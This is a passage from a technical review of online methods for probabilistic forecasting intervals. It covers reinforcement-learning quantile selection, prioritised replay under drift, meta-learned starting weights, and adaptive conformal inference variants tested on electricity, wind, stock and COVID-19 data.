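### An agent that picks the pair of quantiles

A 90% interval can be central, running from the 5% to the 95% quantile, or it can run from, say, the 2.5% to the 92.5% quantile. The second interval is shorter if the distribution has a long upper tail. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the central interval is 2.94 wide and the other is 2.56 wide.

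Zhang and colleagues use a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, to choose the pair of quantile levels every hour. For a 90% interval and three options, the lower level can be 2.5%, 5% or 7.5%, and the upper level is always 90 percentage points higher. The agent is a neural network that estimates the value of each option from the last 168 hourly loads. It usually picks the option with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. Its reward is the negative of the interval score. Only the two quantile networks for the chosen pair then receive the new observation and are updated.

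This reward favours the central interval over the shortest one, because the interval score is proportional to the sum of the pinball losses at the 5% and 95% levels, whichever pair the agent picks, and the expected value of that sum is lowest for the central interval. In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) proved that for broad classes of distributions no score has the shortest interval as its unique optimum. An agent with accurate quantile forecasts should therefore learn to choose the central pair even when the data are skewed.

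Inaccurate quantile forecasts can change this. The table gives the expected interval score for the exponential outcomes, first with correct quantiles and then with the bounds that the squared pinball loss would produce.

| Levels of the two bounds | Interval, correct quantiles | Expected interval score | Interval, squared loss | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% and 92.5% | 0.03 to 2.59 | 4.07 | 0.04 to 3.94 | 4.31 |
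| 5% and 95% | 0.05 to 3.00 | 3.97 | 0.07 to 4.60 | 4.78 |
| 7.5% and 97.5% | 0.08 to 3.69 | 4.17 | 0.11 to 5.77 | 5.84 |

With the squared loss, the upper bound is too high, so the agent does better by leaving the central pair of quantile levels and using a lower level for that bound. For normal outcomes, the central pair has the best expected score under either loss. The agent may thus help with skewed data because it compensates for errors in the quantile networks. Slow learning in the tails could cause similar errors.

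The choice also doesn't require reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues note that the agent's choice does not affect the load. It therefore affects future rewards only by determining which networks are trained. Once the load is known, the score that every other pair would have earned can also be calculated. A simpler method could score every pair and update all the networks each hour, without random trials.

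An agent is more clearly useful when errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other, because the central interval is then not necessarily the best one. Li, Guo and Xu (2025), in *A double deep reinforcement learning-based adaptive framework*, combine a pretrained wind power forecaster with an agent whose reward is based on the cost of running a power system, where a shortage costs far more than a surplus. In simulations with Belgian wind data, the method reduced operating cost only slightly, by 0.36% on a small test grid and 0.76% on a larger one. It reduced a measure of risk by 4.38% and 6.29%, respectively.

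### The test on London electricity load

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on hourly data from 2013 for 251 London customers on a time-of-use tariff. They produced 95% intervals for the customers' total load and 90% intervals for the net load, which is the total load minus wind power output. Wind makes the net load more skewed.

They first compared the agent with online central intervals, which used the same prioritised replay, and varied the number of pairs from 3 to 63. On the load, the agent's interval score fluctuated around that of the central intervals. On the net load, the agent's score was lower, and the gap grew when they added skewed noise to the data. Squared-loss bounds would produce this pattern, but it does not prove that the code used them.

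The comparison with offline-trained forecasters used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing, and the online method kept learning during the test period. Its interval score was 33% better on the load and 22% better on the net load than that of a naive benchmark, which takes its quantiles for each hour from historical data. The method also beat gradient-boosted trees, a mixed-integer optimisation method and a neural network with the same architecture as its own quantile networks. That neural network was the best of the offline forecasters, and its intervals were reliable but wider than the online method's.

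Zhang and colleagues never refitted the offline forecasters during the test period. They expected the optimisation method to improve with a separate model for each month, but did not test this. If the split followed the calendar, training ended in mid-September, so the offline forecasters had no training data from late autumn. The online method could learn from each autumn day during the test period.

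Even the slowest forecaster could have been refitted after every hourly observation. On a laptop, fitting took 0.93 seconds for the boosted trees, 21.5 seconds for the neural network and 1 minute 44 seconds for the optimisation method, compared with 0.097 seconds for one online update. The experiment therefore shows the advantage of continued learning over a frozen model, but not how much of that advantage periodic refitting would have recovered.

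To simulate distribution shift, they replaced the training data with the load of 150 customers on a flat tariff and kept the test data. The online method's interval score stayed close to its earlier value. On the net load, the scores of the boosted trees, the optimisation method and the naive benchmark nearly doubled. If the training and test customers each used similar amounts, the load rose by about two thirds from training to test. A frozen model trained on load relative to its recent average might have handled much of that change.

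The last comparison replaced prioritised sampling with uniform sampling on the original data, without the artificial shift. Uniform sampling gave narrower intervals, but their coverage was far from the target and their interval score was worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of prioritised sampling to more frequent learning from new and difficult observations. Incompletely corrected prioritised sampling would also move the bounds outwards, which would improve the score of intervals that are too narrow. Fujimoto and colleagues found in a standard reinforcement learning benchmark that uniform sampling with a suitably changed loss performed as well as prioritised sampling. Testing prioritised sampling with full correction, or uniform sampling with the equivalent loss, would separate the two explanations.

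### High-loss replay of outdated data

Zhang and colleagues attribute the method's resistance to drift to prioritised sampling, which often draws observations from a new regime because their losses are high. Once the network has adapted, however, its forecasts fit the new regime and the old observations have the high losses.

Sampling by loss cannot distinguish an observation that the network has yet to learn from one that no longer applies. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 observations from an old regime and 1,000 from a new one, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, and the level has fallen by 100 megawatts. A correct forecast of the new 95% quantile is then about 84 megawatts below the average old outcome, so the old outcomes have an average pinball loss of about 79, compared with 1 for new outcomes. Once the priorities are up to date, with σ = 1, 99% of the draws come from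 the old regime. If the level has instead risen by 100 megawatts, the old outcomes lie below the forecast and their loss is only about 6, but they still make up 85% of the draws.

Full correction removes the preference for old data, but the network then learns the quantile of all the old and new data in the buffer, as it would with uniform sampling. As with a moving window, that quantile stays near the old level after a fall until old observations make up less than 5% of the buffer. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm never discards observations, so it would take about 19,000 new ones, or more than two years of hourly data, to reduce 1,000 old ones to 5% of the buffer. Prioritised replay can react faster than this only if the correction is incomplete, which moves the forecast away from the quantile.

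These figures assume that the inputs do not reveal the regime. If they do, the network can learn a separate forecast for each regime, and old observations do little harm. The artificial shift in the London test was milder in this way, because the inputs were the previous week's loads, which showed the higher level. A harder test would change the outcomes that follow from the same inputs.

The simplest protection against outdated data is a buffer that discards its oldest observations, but this can remove examples of rare conditions. Several recent forecasting methods keep two kinds of memory. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026) combines the 300 most recent observations with a store of older data. It draws from the older data with probability 0.8, which protects long-term knowledge but leaves only a fifth of the draws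 for recent data. *Unmix Drift* (2026) describes DSOF, a forecaster that adjusts quickly to recent data and updates more slowly by replay.

A small buffer also requires a rule for choosing which observations to keep. *Attention-based Experience Replay Framework for Continual Learning* (2026) compares random selection, selection by loss and selection by a trained attention module. Selecting by loss carries the same risk as sampling by loss. In reinforcement learning, *Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay* adjusts priorities for how reliable each error is. A quantile forecaster would need a similar adjustment, because some outcomes exceed even a perfect forecast and training cannot remove their high loss.

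*Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) uses no buffer, on the grounds that stored observations become outdated when regimes alternate. It keeps a pool of forecasters, each with a short statistical description of the data it fits. For new data, it retrieves the forecaster with the closest description. It adds a forecaster when it detects a shift and removes obsolete ones to save memory.

Little of this recent work concerns prediction intervals. For example, the model in the stateful replay paper's electricity test is trained on squared error, and the paper's advice that a few hundred stored examples suffice may not hold for extreme quantiles. In a buffer of 300 observations, only about 15 outcomes lie above a correct forecast of the 95% quantile, and they are spread over all the conditions the network has to distinguish.

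### A starting point that adapts quickly

A method can train the network in advance, instead of storing old data, so that a few new observations are enough to adapt it. *An Adaptive Approach for Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting Based on Meta-Learning* (Meng, Guo and Sun, 2023) does this for quantile forecasts. During offline training, an inner loop takes four gradient steps from the starting weights on data from one forecasting task, such as wind power two hours ahead. An outer loop then measures the adapted network's pinball loss on other data from the same task and changes the starting weights to lower this loss across all tasks.

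In operation, the network trains on only the three latest observations with known outcomes. A forgetting factor of 0.4 gives them weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.16, so the newest has 64% of the total weight. The network takes four gradient steps on them before its next forecast. Whenever the task changes, it returns to its starting parameters, which undoes any harm from earlier updates. On average, three observations include only 0.15 outcomes above a correct forecast of the 95% quantile, so the shape of the tails must come almost entirely from offline training. The updates mostly shift the whole distribution.

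Meng and colleagues tested this on two years of five-minute data from an Australian wind farm, holding out the last 40%. The offline tasks were to forecast 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 hours ahead, and the online tasks 0.75, 1.5 and 3 hours ahead. They compared the method with three other starting points, all given the same online updates. The table shows the pinball loss, summed over levels from 5% to 95% on data scaled to between 0 and 1.

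| Starting point | Task changes every 0.5 hours | Every 4 hours | Every 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.222 | 0.149 | 0.106 |
| Trained on all tasks together | 0.194 | 0.119 | 0.091 |
| Average of the weights of separately trained networks | 0.251 | 0.127 | 0.099 |
| Meta-learned | 0.160 | 0.109 | 0.079 |

The network with the meta-learned starting point had the lowest loss throughout, 8% to 18% below the next best. When the task changed every half hour, 9.4% of outcomes fell outside its 90% intervals, compared with 26.3% for the averaged network. In a second test, the network trained on four wind farms and then forecast a fifth nearby, which was treated as newly opened. Its loss was 6% to 10% below the next best at each lead time, but the test covered a single day.

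In a further comparison, a network with meta-learned starting weights had a loss of 0.045 after five passes over only 10 observations of a new task, whereas one with random starting weights still had a loss of 0.231 after five passes over 10,000. Five passes can hardly train a network with 16 recurrent layers from scratch, so the table's comparison with training on all tasks together is more demanding. None of the tests included a meta-learned network without online updates, so they show the value of the starting point, but not how much the updates contributed or how long the starting point remains useful as the wind farm's behaviour drifts away from the training data.

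## Correcting the interval instead of the model

Adjusting a single number, the threshold that sets how far the interval extends beyond the forecast, takes less computation than updating the quantile model. Because the model stays unchanged, this works with any forecaster, including one that is impractical to retrain or that belongs to someone else. It also guarantees that the long-run share of misses approaches its target however the data change.

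### Adaptive conformal inference

Split conformal prediction takes its threshold from the sorted past scores, at about the 90% position for a 90% interval. After a shift, that position no longer gives 90% coverage, but another position may. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore replace the fixed α with a working level α_t that changes after every outcome:

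α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − miss_t).

After each outcome, the method updates α_t by the rule α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t), where α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The threshold at time t is the 1 − α_t quantile of the stored scores. "Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift" uses γ = 0.005. With α = 0.1, a miss then lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. A miss at α_t = 0.1 therefore moves the threshold from the 90% quantile of past scores to the 90.45% quantile.

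They tested adaptive conformal inference (ACI) on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, using a standard volatility model refitted every day to the latest 1,250 trading days. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with α_t fixed at 0.1. Over 500-day windows, ACI's coverage stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. The fixed version's coverage strayed far from 90% on four of the stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Both versions refitted the model and renewed the stored scores daily, so the difference comes entirely from updating α_t.

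The choice of score also affected how much ACI's coverage varied. Gibbs and Candès divided each absolute error by the volatility forecast, which kept the distribution of scores fairly stable. With the raw absolute error, coverage varied much more because the threshold had to follow changes in volatility.

In their second test, they forecast county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, ordering about 3,000 counties by time zone from east to west to imitate the order in which results arrive. The fixed version's coverage dropped well below 90% when the time zone changed, while ACI's stayed close to 90% over windows of 300 counties.

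The working level α_t can leave the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the required quantile lies beyond the largest stored score, so the interval is infinite. Above 1, the interval is empty. With a step size of γ = 0.1, two misses in a row take α_t from 0.1 to −0.08, and the next eight intervals are infinite. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) tests ACI with this step size on Amazon's share price from 2006 to 2014. ACI's coverage stayed very close to 90%, but only because it frequently produced infinite intervals.

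### The threshold update

Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this by moving the threshold q itself:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η × (miss_t − α).

The threshold rises by η(1 − α) after a miss and falls by ηα after a hit. This update is the subgradient step on the pinball loss for an intercept-only quantile model, with the score as the outcome and 1 − α as the quantile level τ. Like the 95% forecast in the demand example, the threshold rises in large steps and falls in small ones, and the size of each step doesn't depend on how far the score was from the threshold.

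ACI performs the same update on a different scale. If we replace each new score with its rank among the past scores, as a fraction between 0 and 1, then 1 − α_t is a threshold for that rank. Once this threshold passes 1, the interval becomes infinite, whereas a threshold on the original scale can exceed every past score and remain finite. With a large step size on the Amazon data, the threshold update controlled coverage as tightly as ACI did, with much milder corrections. A user could also cap ACI's intervals at a finite width, but Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this loses the coverage guarantee. In their tests, the threshold update had similar coverage to the capped version and usually narrower intervals.

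### Why long-run coverage holds

The proof adds up the updates. When we sum the equation for q_{t+1} over T steps, every intermediate threshold appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

q_{T+1} − q_1 = η × [sum of (miss_t − α) over the T steps].

The sum on the right is the number of misses minus the target, αT. It equals the threshold's net change divided by η.

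Suppose that all scores lie between 0 and B and that the threshold starts in this range. When the threshold is at or above B, no score exceeds it, so the next step lowers it. It therefore never rises above B + η(1 − α). When the threshold is below 0, every score exceeds it, so the next step raises it, and it never falls below −ηα. Its net change is therefore at most B + η in either direction. The surplus is then at most (B + η)/η, and the share of misses over T steps differs from α by at most (B + η)/(ηT).

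This argument doesn't use probability, so it holds even if an adversary sees each interval before choosing the outcome. The user doesn't need to know B.

With α = 0.1, B = 1 and η = 0.05, a miss adds 0.045 to the threshold and a hit removes 0.005. The number of misses can differ from its target by at most 1.05/0.05 = 21, whatever the length of the stream. Over 1,000 steps this is 2.1 percentage points, so coverage lies between 87.9% and 92.1%. Over 100 steps it is 21 points, which allows coverage as low as 69%. For ACI with γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the bound is 181 misses, so guaranteeing coverage within one point of the target would take 18,100 observations, or about 72 years of trading days. ACI's actual coverage is usually much closer to the target, because the bound covers the worst case, in which α_t moves across its whole range.

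The equation also shows how many extra misses a shift causes. If a jump in the scores requires a threshold 0.45 higher, the surplus has to reach 0.45/0.05 = 9 misses before the threshold reaches that level. The quickest way to get there is ten misses in a row, one of which the 10% target allows. If the scores later return to their old level, the threshold needs 90 consecutive hits to come back down, which cancels the surplus. Average coverage over both periods is then 90%, but the extra misses all fall in the turbulent period and the overly wide intervals in the calm one.

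### Correct coverage from useless intervals

The bound on the surplus shrinks as η grows, so it is tightest for absurdly large steps. Suppose the scores still lie between 0 and 1, but η is 100 and the threshold starts at 0. The first outcome is a miss, which raises the threshold to 90. Each of the next nine outcomes is a hit and lowers the threshold by 10, which brings it back to 0, and the cycle repeats. In each cycle, one interval has zero width and the other nine are far wider than any possible error. Coverage is exactly 90% and the surplus never exceeds one miss, but the intervals are as useless as those that alternate between zero and infinite width.

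Such intervals have a high pinball loss. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best fixed threshold is 0.9 and its average loss is 0.045. The cycle above has an average loss of 4.5, a hundred times as much, and infinite intervals have an infinite loss. A bound on regret, the loss in excess of the best fixed threshold, can therefore rule out intervals that the coverage guarantee allows. In *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) prove that, for one threshold starting at 0, the average regret is at most B²/(ηT) + η/2. After 1,000 steps with η = 0.05, this bound is 0.045. With η = 100 it is about 50, so it rules out very little.

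A regret bound cannot replace the coverage guarantee either. If every score is 0.5 and the threshold stays at 0.4999, the average loss is only 0.00009, but every outcome is a miss. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-informed Online Conformal Prediction*, note that without assumptions about the data, neither bound implies the other. Regret is also measured against the best fixed threshold, which can be a weak standard when the scores keep changing, since any fixed threshold is then wrong most of the time.

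### Accumulated errors and forecast scores

Engineers regulate heaters and motors with PID controllers, which respond to the current error (the proportional part), its running total (the integral part) and its trend (the derivative part). Angelopoulos and colleagues set thresholds the same way, using the threshold update as the proportional part and adding the other two.

If the first t steps produce a surplus of x misses, the integral part adds K × tan(x log t / (tC)) to the threshold, where K and C are constants that the user sets. This correction is small for a small surplus, then grows steeply and becomes infinite at a limit. An infinite interval cannot miss, so the surplus can hardly pass the limit, and the coverage guarantee holds even if the scores are unbounded. But the permitted gap between the share of misses and α shrinks only like 1/log t, so it takes a million observations to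 halve the gap permitted after 1,000.

Angelopoulos and colleagues deliberately chose a very small step size for Google's share price, and the integral part steadied coverage for most of the series. Coverage oscillated more towards the end. They attribute this partly to the running total of errors, which covers the whole past and can be close to zero while recent coverage is poor. They suggest totalling the errors over a recent window instead.

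The derivative part uses a second model, the scorecaster, to forecast the next score's quantile. It helps when the forecaster's errors follow a pattern. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to 80% intervals for COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead, starting from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's combined forecast. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the original intervals missed eight times and the corrected ones three times. The scorecaster used forecasts, cases and deaths from all 50 states. Most states had their winter wave at about the same time, so errors in other states helped predict errors in California.

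If the errors have no pattern, the scorecaster only adds noise to the threshold, and the intervals become wider or less stable. Angelopoulos and colleagues found this in some of their stock experiments, using one general-purpose scorecaster throughout.

A controller of this kind also has several constants to set. In *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran 343 PID controllers on one simulated stream, with different constants but the same forecasts, scores and scorecaster. Each covered between 90.1% and 90.9% of outcomes, but their interval widths differed. Their method, PID-Expert, averages the controllers' thresholds, giving more weight to those that have recently had narrow intervals and few misses. It raises the penalty for a miss whenever the combined interval misses, because the combined interval's misses can differ from those of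 the individual controllers. Its average width was 0.352, 2% narrower than the 0.360 of a controller chosen in advance. The narrowest controller in hindsight with at least 90% coverage had an average width of 0.348, 3% narrower than the one chosen in advance.

### Feedback from the size of the error

The threshold update reacts to a narrow miss and a huge one in the same way. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series*, add a term that depends on the distance d = s − q between the score and the threshold:

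q_{t+1} = q_t + η × [miss_t − α + d × g(d)].

The function g is the slope of an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. In the experiments it is bell-shaped, with a peak of 0.25 at d = 0. The table gives the resulting change in the threshold, in units of η, for α = 0.1.

| Score relative to threshold | Plain update | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 above | +0.9 | +0.025 | +0.925 |
| 1.5 above | +0.9 | +0.22 | +1.12 |
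| 10 above | +0.9 | +0.0005 | +0.90 |
| 0.1 below | −0.1 | −0.025 | −0.125 |
| 1.5 below | −0.1 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| 10 below | −0.1 | −0.0005 | −0.10 |

The extra term has its largest relative effect after hits, when an interval that is moderately too wide narrows three times as fast as under the plain update. The term shrinks toward zero at large distances so that a single faulty reading cannot move the threshold too far. Its size also depends on the units. A miss by 1.5 megawatts gets nearly the largest possible extra adjustment, but the same miss recorded as 1,500 kilowatts gets none unless the user rescales the curve.

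The extra terms do not cancel in the telescoping sum, so error-quantified conformal inference (ECI) has a weaker long-run guarantee. Wu and colleagues bound the gap between the share of misses and α by the sum of two parts, only one of which can shrink as the stream grows. The other is larger than B times the steepest slope of the curve. That slope is 0.25 in their experiments, so with scores up to 1 this part exceeds 25 percentage points. For a 90% target, the bound therefore allows coverage as low as 65%, however long the stream.

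Wu and colleagues also prove that, for α = 0.1, at most one miss occurs in any ten consecutive steps. The guarantee requires a step size of more than 20B, where B is the largest possible score. This is about 200 times the step size Angelopoulos and colleagues usually use, a tenth of the largest recent score. A single miss then raises the threshold by more than 18B, so the guarantee relies on the same mechanism that produces the useless intervals with η = 100.

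In the experiments, ECI and its two variants had coverage between 89.3% and 90.2% for a 90% target. One variant drops the extra term at small distances, where the term might overcorrect. The other averages the feedback over past steps, with weights that fall by 5% for each step back.

### Using the distribution of recent scores

All these corrections are mostly responses to past misses. Conformal optimistic prediction (COP), the method of Hu and colleagues, also checks each new threshold against the recent scores before using it:

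1. It updates a hidden threshold in the usual way, by η(miss_t − α), where the miss refers to the interval actually issued.
2. It computes the share of the last 100 scores that the hidden threshold would have admitted.
3. It lowers the threshold for the next interval if this share is above 1 − α and raises it if the share is below. The adjustment is the difference between the two times a factor, which was half the step size in the experiments.

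With η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, if the hidden threshold covers 97 of the last 100 scores, COP issues a threshold 0.00175 lower. If it covers only 60, COP issues one 0.0075 higher. These adjustments do not accumulate, because the next update starts from the hidden threshold. The largest possible adjustment is 0.0225, half the effect of a single miss, so COP cannot catch up with a large jump much faster than the plain update. It mainly smooths the threshold's fluctuations.

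The long-run guarantee holds even if the estimated distribution is completely wrong. With B = 1 and η = 0.05, Hu and colleagues' bound on surplus misses is about 25, compared with 21 for the plain update.

Their experiments compare the methods on daily share prices, half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales and daily temperatures in Delhi. The table gives the average width of 90% intervals around the forecasts of two models: Prophet, which fits a trend, seasons and holidays, and an autoregressive model, which is a linear function of the last three values. Coverage was between 89.5% and 90.7% in every case.

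| Data and forecaster | Threshold update | Conformal PID | ECI | COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Prophet | 55.15 | 52.56 | 47.00 | 39.86 |
| Amazon, autoregressive | 19.10 | 59.22 | 17.12 | 17.09 |
| Google, Prophet | 57.60 | 57.47 | 56.06 | 49.72 |
| Google, autoregressive | 33.76 | 64.88 | 19.95 | 19.87 |
| Electricity, Prophet | 0.433 | 0.207 | 0.384 | 0.385 |
| Electricity, autoregressive | 0.133 | 0.434 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
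| Temperature, Prophet | 7.54 | 7.65 | 7.20 | 7.05 |
| Temperature, autoregressive | 6.82 | 8.92 | 6.39 | 5.85 |

ECI and COP gave narrower intervals than the plain update in every row, by 3% to 41%. COP's intervals were clearly narrower than ECI's in only three rows, the two with Prophet on share prices and the last one. ACI had an infinite average width on every data set, although its median width was often close to that of the others. On Amazon with Prophet, a method that forecasts the scores with a linear autoregression gave even narrower intervals, with a width of 31.42 and 89.3% coverage.

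The choice of forecaster usually mattered more than the correction. On the Amazon data, replacing Prophet with the autoregressive model narrowed the intervals from the plain update, ECI and COP by 57% to 65%. The scorecaster in conformal PID helped with one forecaster and hurt with the other. With Prophet on electricity demand, conformal PID halved the width, partly because it used extra inputs, such as demand and prices in neighbouring Victoria, that the other methods did not. With the more accurate autoregressive forecaster, it more than tripled the width.

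These comparisons make every method look somewhat better than it would on a live stream, where the user has to choose the step size in advance. Wu and colleagues reported the best result for each method from a range of step sizes, and their figures for the older methods match those of Hu and colleagues.

Both groups also used the simulated stream of Barber and colleagues with two abrupt changes in the coefficients, but it is a poor test of adaptation in these experiments. The squared coefficients add up to 5 in every regime and the noise has variance 1, so the outcome is normal with variance 6 throughout. The forecasters use only the time and past outcomes, so the distribution they forecast doesn't change. A fixed 90% interval would be 8.06 wide. With the autoregressive model, the intervals were 8.39 wide for the plain update, 8.17 for ECI and 8.18 for COP. In the simulation with gradual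 drift, the variance does change, falling from 6 to 3.5 and rising again. The widths there were 7.15, 7.06 and 7.09, so the refinements narrowed the intervals by only about 1%.

### Several quantile levels kept in order

Many users need several quantiles at once. Updating the threshold for each level separately can make the forecasts cross, so that, for example, the forecast of the 60% quantile lies below that of the median. Ding and colleagues ran separate updates for the 23 levels of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub and found at least one crossing at 87% of time steps on average.

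Suppose the 50% forecast is 100, the 60% forecast is 100.2 and the step size η is 1. An outcome of 100.1 lies above the first and below the second, so the 50% forecast rises by 0.5 to 100.5 and the 60% forecast falls by 0.4 to 99.8. The forecasts have now crossed, and a natural repair is to publish their average, 100.15, for both levels. If the next outcome is 100.3, it lies above both published forecasts, but the update for the 50% level still counts it as covered because its own forecast was 100.5. The coverage guarantee therefore applies to the unpublished forecasts. Ding and colleagues prove that, for every step size, averaging or sorting crossed forecasts can leave the long-run coverage wrong at some level.

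Their method, MultiQT, also keeps hidden forecasts and publishes an ordered version, but it updates the hidden forecasts using the hits and misses of the published ones. In the example, both levels record a miss at 100.3, and the hidden forecasts become 101.0 and 100.4. They are still crossed, but the gap has narrowed from 0.7 to 0.6. As long as the published forecasts coincide and the underlying forecast stays the same, both levels record the same result, and the gap narrows by 0.1 at every step. The telescoping sum works as before, because the surplus at each level equals the movement of its hidden correction divided by η. Ding and colleagues prove that the hidden corrections cannot drift too fast, so the difference between actual and target coverage shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, or 1/T if all levels start from the same point forecast. They also prove a regret bound, which favours smaller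 steps than the coverage bound does.

MultiQT was tested on weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in 50 states, made by 15 teams one to four weeks ahead. For every team and lead time, the average gap between actual and target coverage fell, in most cases to nearly zero. The method enforces long-run coverage by design, so the pinball loss is the harder test, and it stayed about the same or improved slightly. Results were similar for day-ahead forecasts at 264 wind and 226 solar sites in Texas. The original wind forecasts were generally too high and the solar intervals too narrow. MultiQT corrected both and clearly reduced the loss for solar power, where the original coverage was very poor.

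### A width factor for data streams

*Adaptive approaches towards fully incremental prediction interval for data stream regression* (Sun, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler rule for correcting the width, called AdaPI. It starts from a 95% interval for normally distributed errors, which is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the errors so far, and multiplies the width by a factor that depends on the coverage so far. In the linear version, the factor is 1 at 95% coverage, rises by 0.18 for each percentage point below that, and falls by 0.18 for each point above. At 93% coverage it is 1.36, and at 100% it reaches its lower limit of 0.1.

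The factor depends only on the coverage, not on its own past values, so a lasting correction requires coverage to stay off target. On a data set of bicycle rentals, for example, the uncorrected intervals covered 89.6% of outcomes, while AdaPI's covered 93.5% and were 24% wider. If coverage reached 95%, the factor would return to 1 and the intervals to their old width. Sun, Pfahringer and colleagues argue informally that coverage settles near the target for independent data from one distribution, but this requires the uncorrected interval to be nearly right already. The threshold update leaves no such gap, because the threshold stays where past misses have moved it.

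AdaPI reacts faster to a shift if it measures coverage over recent observations instead of since the start. Suppose a shift after 125,000 observations lowers coverage from 95% to 80%. After another 1,000 observations, coverage since the start is still 94.9%, so the factor is only 1.02. Coverage over the last 500 observations would be 80%, which gives a factor of 3.7.

Sun, Pfahringer and colleagues compared AdaPI with five conformal methods on 16 data sets at a 95% target. When all methods calibrated on the whole stream so far, AdaPI's linear version had the best average rank for both coverage and width. When the methods used only the last 500 observations, ACI ranked first for coverage and the linear version still ranked first for width. On the bicycle data with this window, ACI covered 95.0% of outcomes with intervals nearly twice as wide as AdaPI's, which covered 93.5%.

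Conformal PID covered only 62% to 74% of outcomes on four of the data sets, despite its long-run guarantee. The guarantee's bound on the gap between actual and target coverage shrinks slowly, so it allows large gaps even after tens of thousands of observations. Constants that are too small for the scale of the scores could also explain the result, for example when the scores are errors in house prices measured in dollars. The threshold would then need very many misses to reach the right level.

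## Whether to update the model, the correction or both

A moving threshold reaches its long-run coverage target whatever the forecaster predicts, so one option is to update only the threshold. Huang and Qiu (2025), in *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model*, point out that retraining a deep network can take too much computation to be practical, especially for forecasters built on large language models. Moving a threshold takes almost none by comparison. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026), for example, applies the threshold update to the intervals of AI weather forecasts.

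Chrétien and colleagues object that an outdated model keeps making large errors, and that a threshold can restore coverage only by widening every interval. Either position can be right, depending on what has changed.

### What a moving threshold can repair

Suppose a model forecasts demand as 120 megawatts plus 10 for each unit of standardised temperature, and the noise around the forecast is normal with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows how wide the interval must be, in megawatts, for 90% coverage after different changes, once the correction has settled.

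| Change | One threshold for both bounds | Separate corrections for the two bounds | Refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Noise doubles to 20 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Demand rises by 20 at every temperature | 66 | 33 | 33 |
| Temperature effect changes from +10 to −10 | 74 | 74 | 33 |

When only the noise changes, refitting the model does not help. When demand rises at every temperature, a single threshold has to raise the upper bound enough to cover the new level, and it lowers the lower bound by the same amount, into a range where almost no outcomes fall. Separate corrections for the two bounds can move both up and keep the old width.

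No constant correction helps when the temperature effect reverses, because the forecasts are then too high on hot days and too low on cold ones. Intervals based on the threshold contain almost every outcome on days of average temperature, but only 37% of outcomes on days two standard deviations hotter or colder.

*OmniST* (2026) describes a forecaster for sensor networks that sets its interval width from its most recent errors and multiplies that width by an ACI correction. The paper calls the resulting wider intervals unavoidable. They are unavoidable if the noise has grown, but not if the errors have grown because the model is out of date.

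A frozen model can also become inadequate when only the inputs change. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) simulated streams of 10,000 observations with ten inputs and fixed coefficients. It compared a linear model fitted to 100 earlier observations with one that takes a gradient step after every outcome. Both methods recalibrate when a test detects drift. The updated model had narrower intervals and steadier coverage, whether the mean or the variance of the inputs shifted.

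This is because small errors in the coefficients matter more when the inputs are large. In a fit to 100 observations, the squared coefficient errors add up to about 0.11. With inputs of standard deviation 1, this raises the error variance from 1 to 1.11. With inputs of standard deviation 10, as at the end of one of the streams, it raises the variance to about 12, and the intervals must be 3.5 times as wide as they would be for the noise alone. Part of the fixed model's disadvantage therefore comes from its small training set. If it had learned from 10,000 observations, its coefficient errors would add only about 0.1 to the variance even at the end of the stream.

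### Four combinations on seven streams

Chrétien and colleagues tested four combinations of model update and threshold update, all with linear models and a 90% target.

| Method | Linear model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Least squares on all past data | 90% quantile of all past scores |
| Reweighted scores | Least squares on all past data | 90% quantile, with more weight on recent scores |
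| Forgetting model | Least squares with more weight on recent data | 90% quantile, with more weight on recent scores |
| Constant memory | Least squares with more weight on recent data | Threshold update, which stores a single number |

The benchmark is weighted full conformal prediction. For each candidate value of the next outcome, this method refits the model as if that value had occurred, and includes the value in the interval if its score is not too large compared with the other scores. It uses the same weights as the forgetting model but stores the whole history.

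The synthetic streams have 2,000 steps and four inputs, and follow the design of Barber and colleagues. On the stable stream, all four methods covered between 89.4% and 89.7% of outcomes, and their interval widths were within 2% of each other, so giving old data less weight did almost no harm.

On the stream with two abrupt changes, the equal-weights method covered 84.4%. Reweighting the scores raised coverage to 89.1%, but the intervals averaged 7.13 wide, 72% wider than the benchmark's 4.15. The forgetting model covered 90.3% with a width of 4.20. The constant-memory version covered only 87.6%, because its threshold moves in small steps and recovers slowly after each change.

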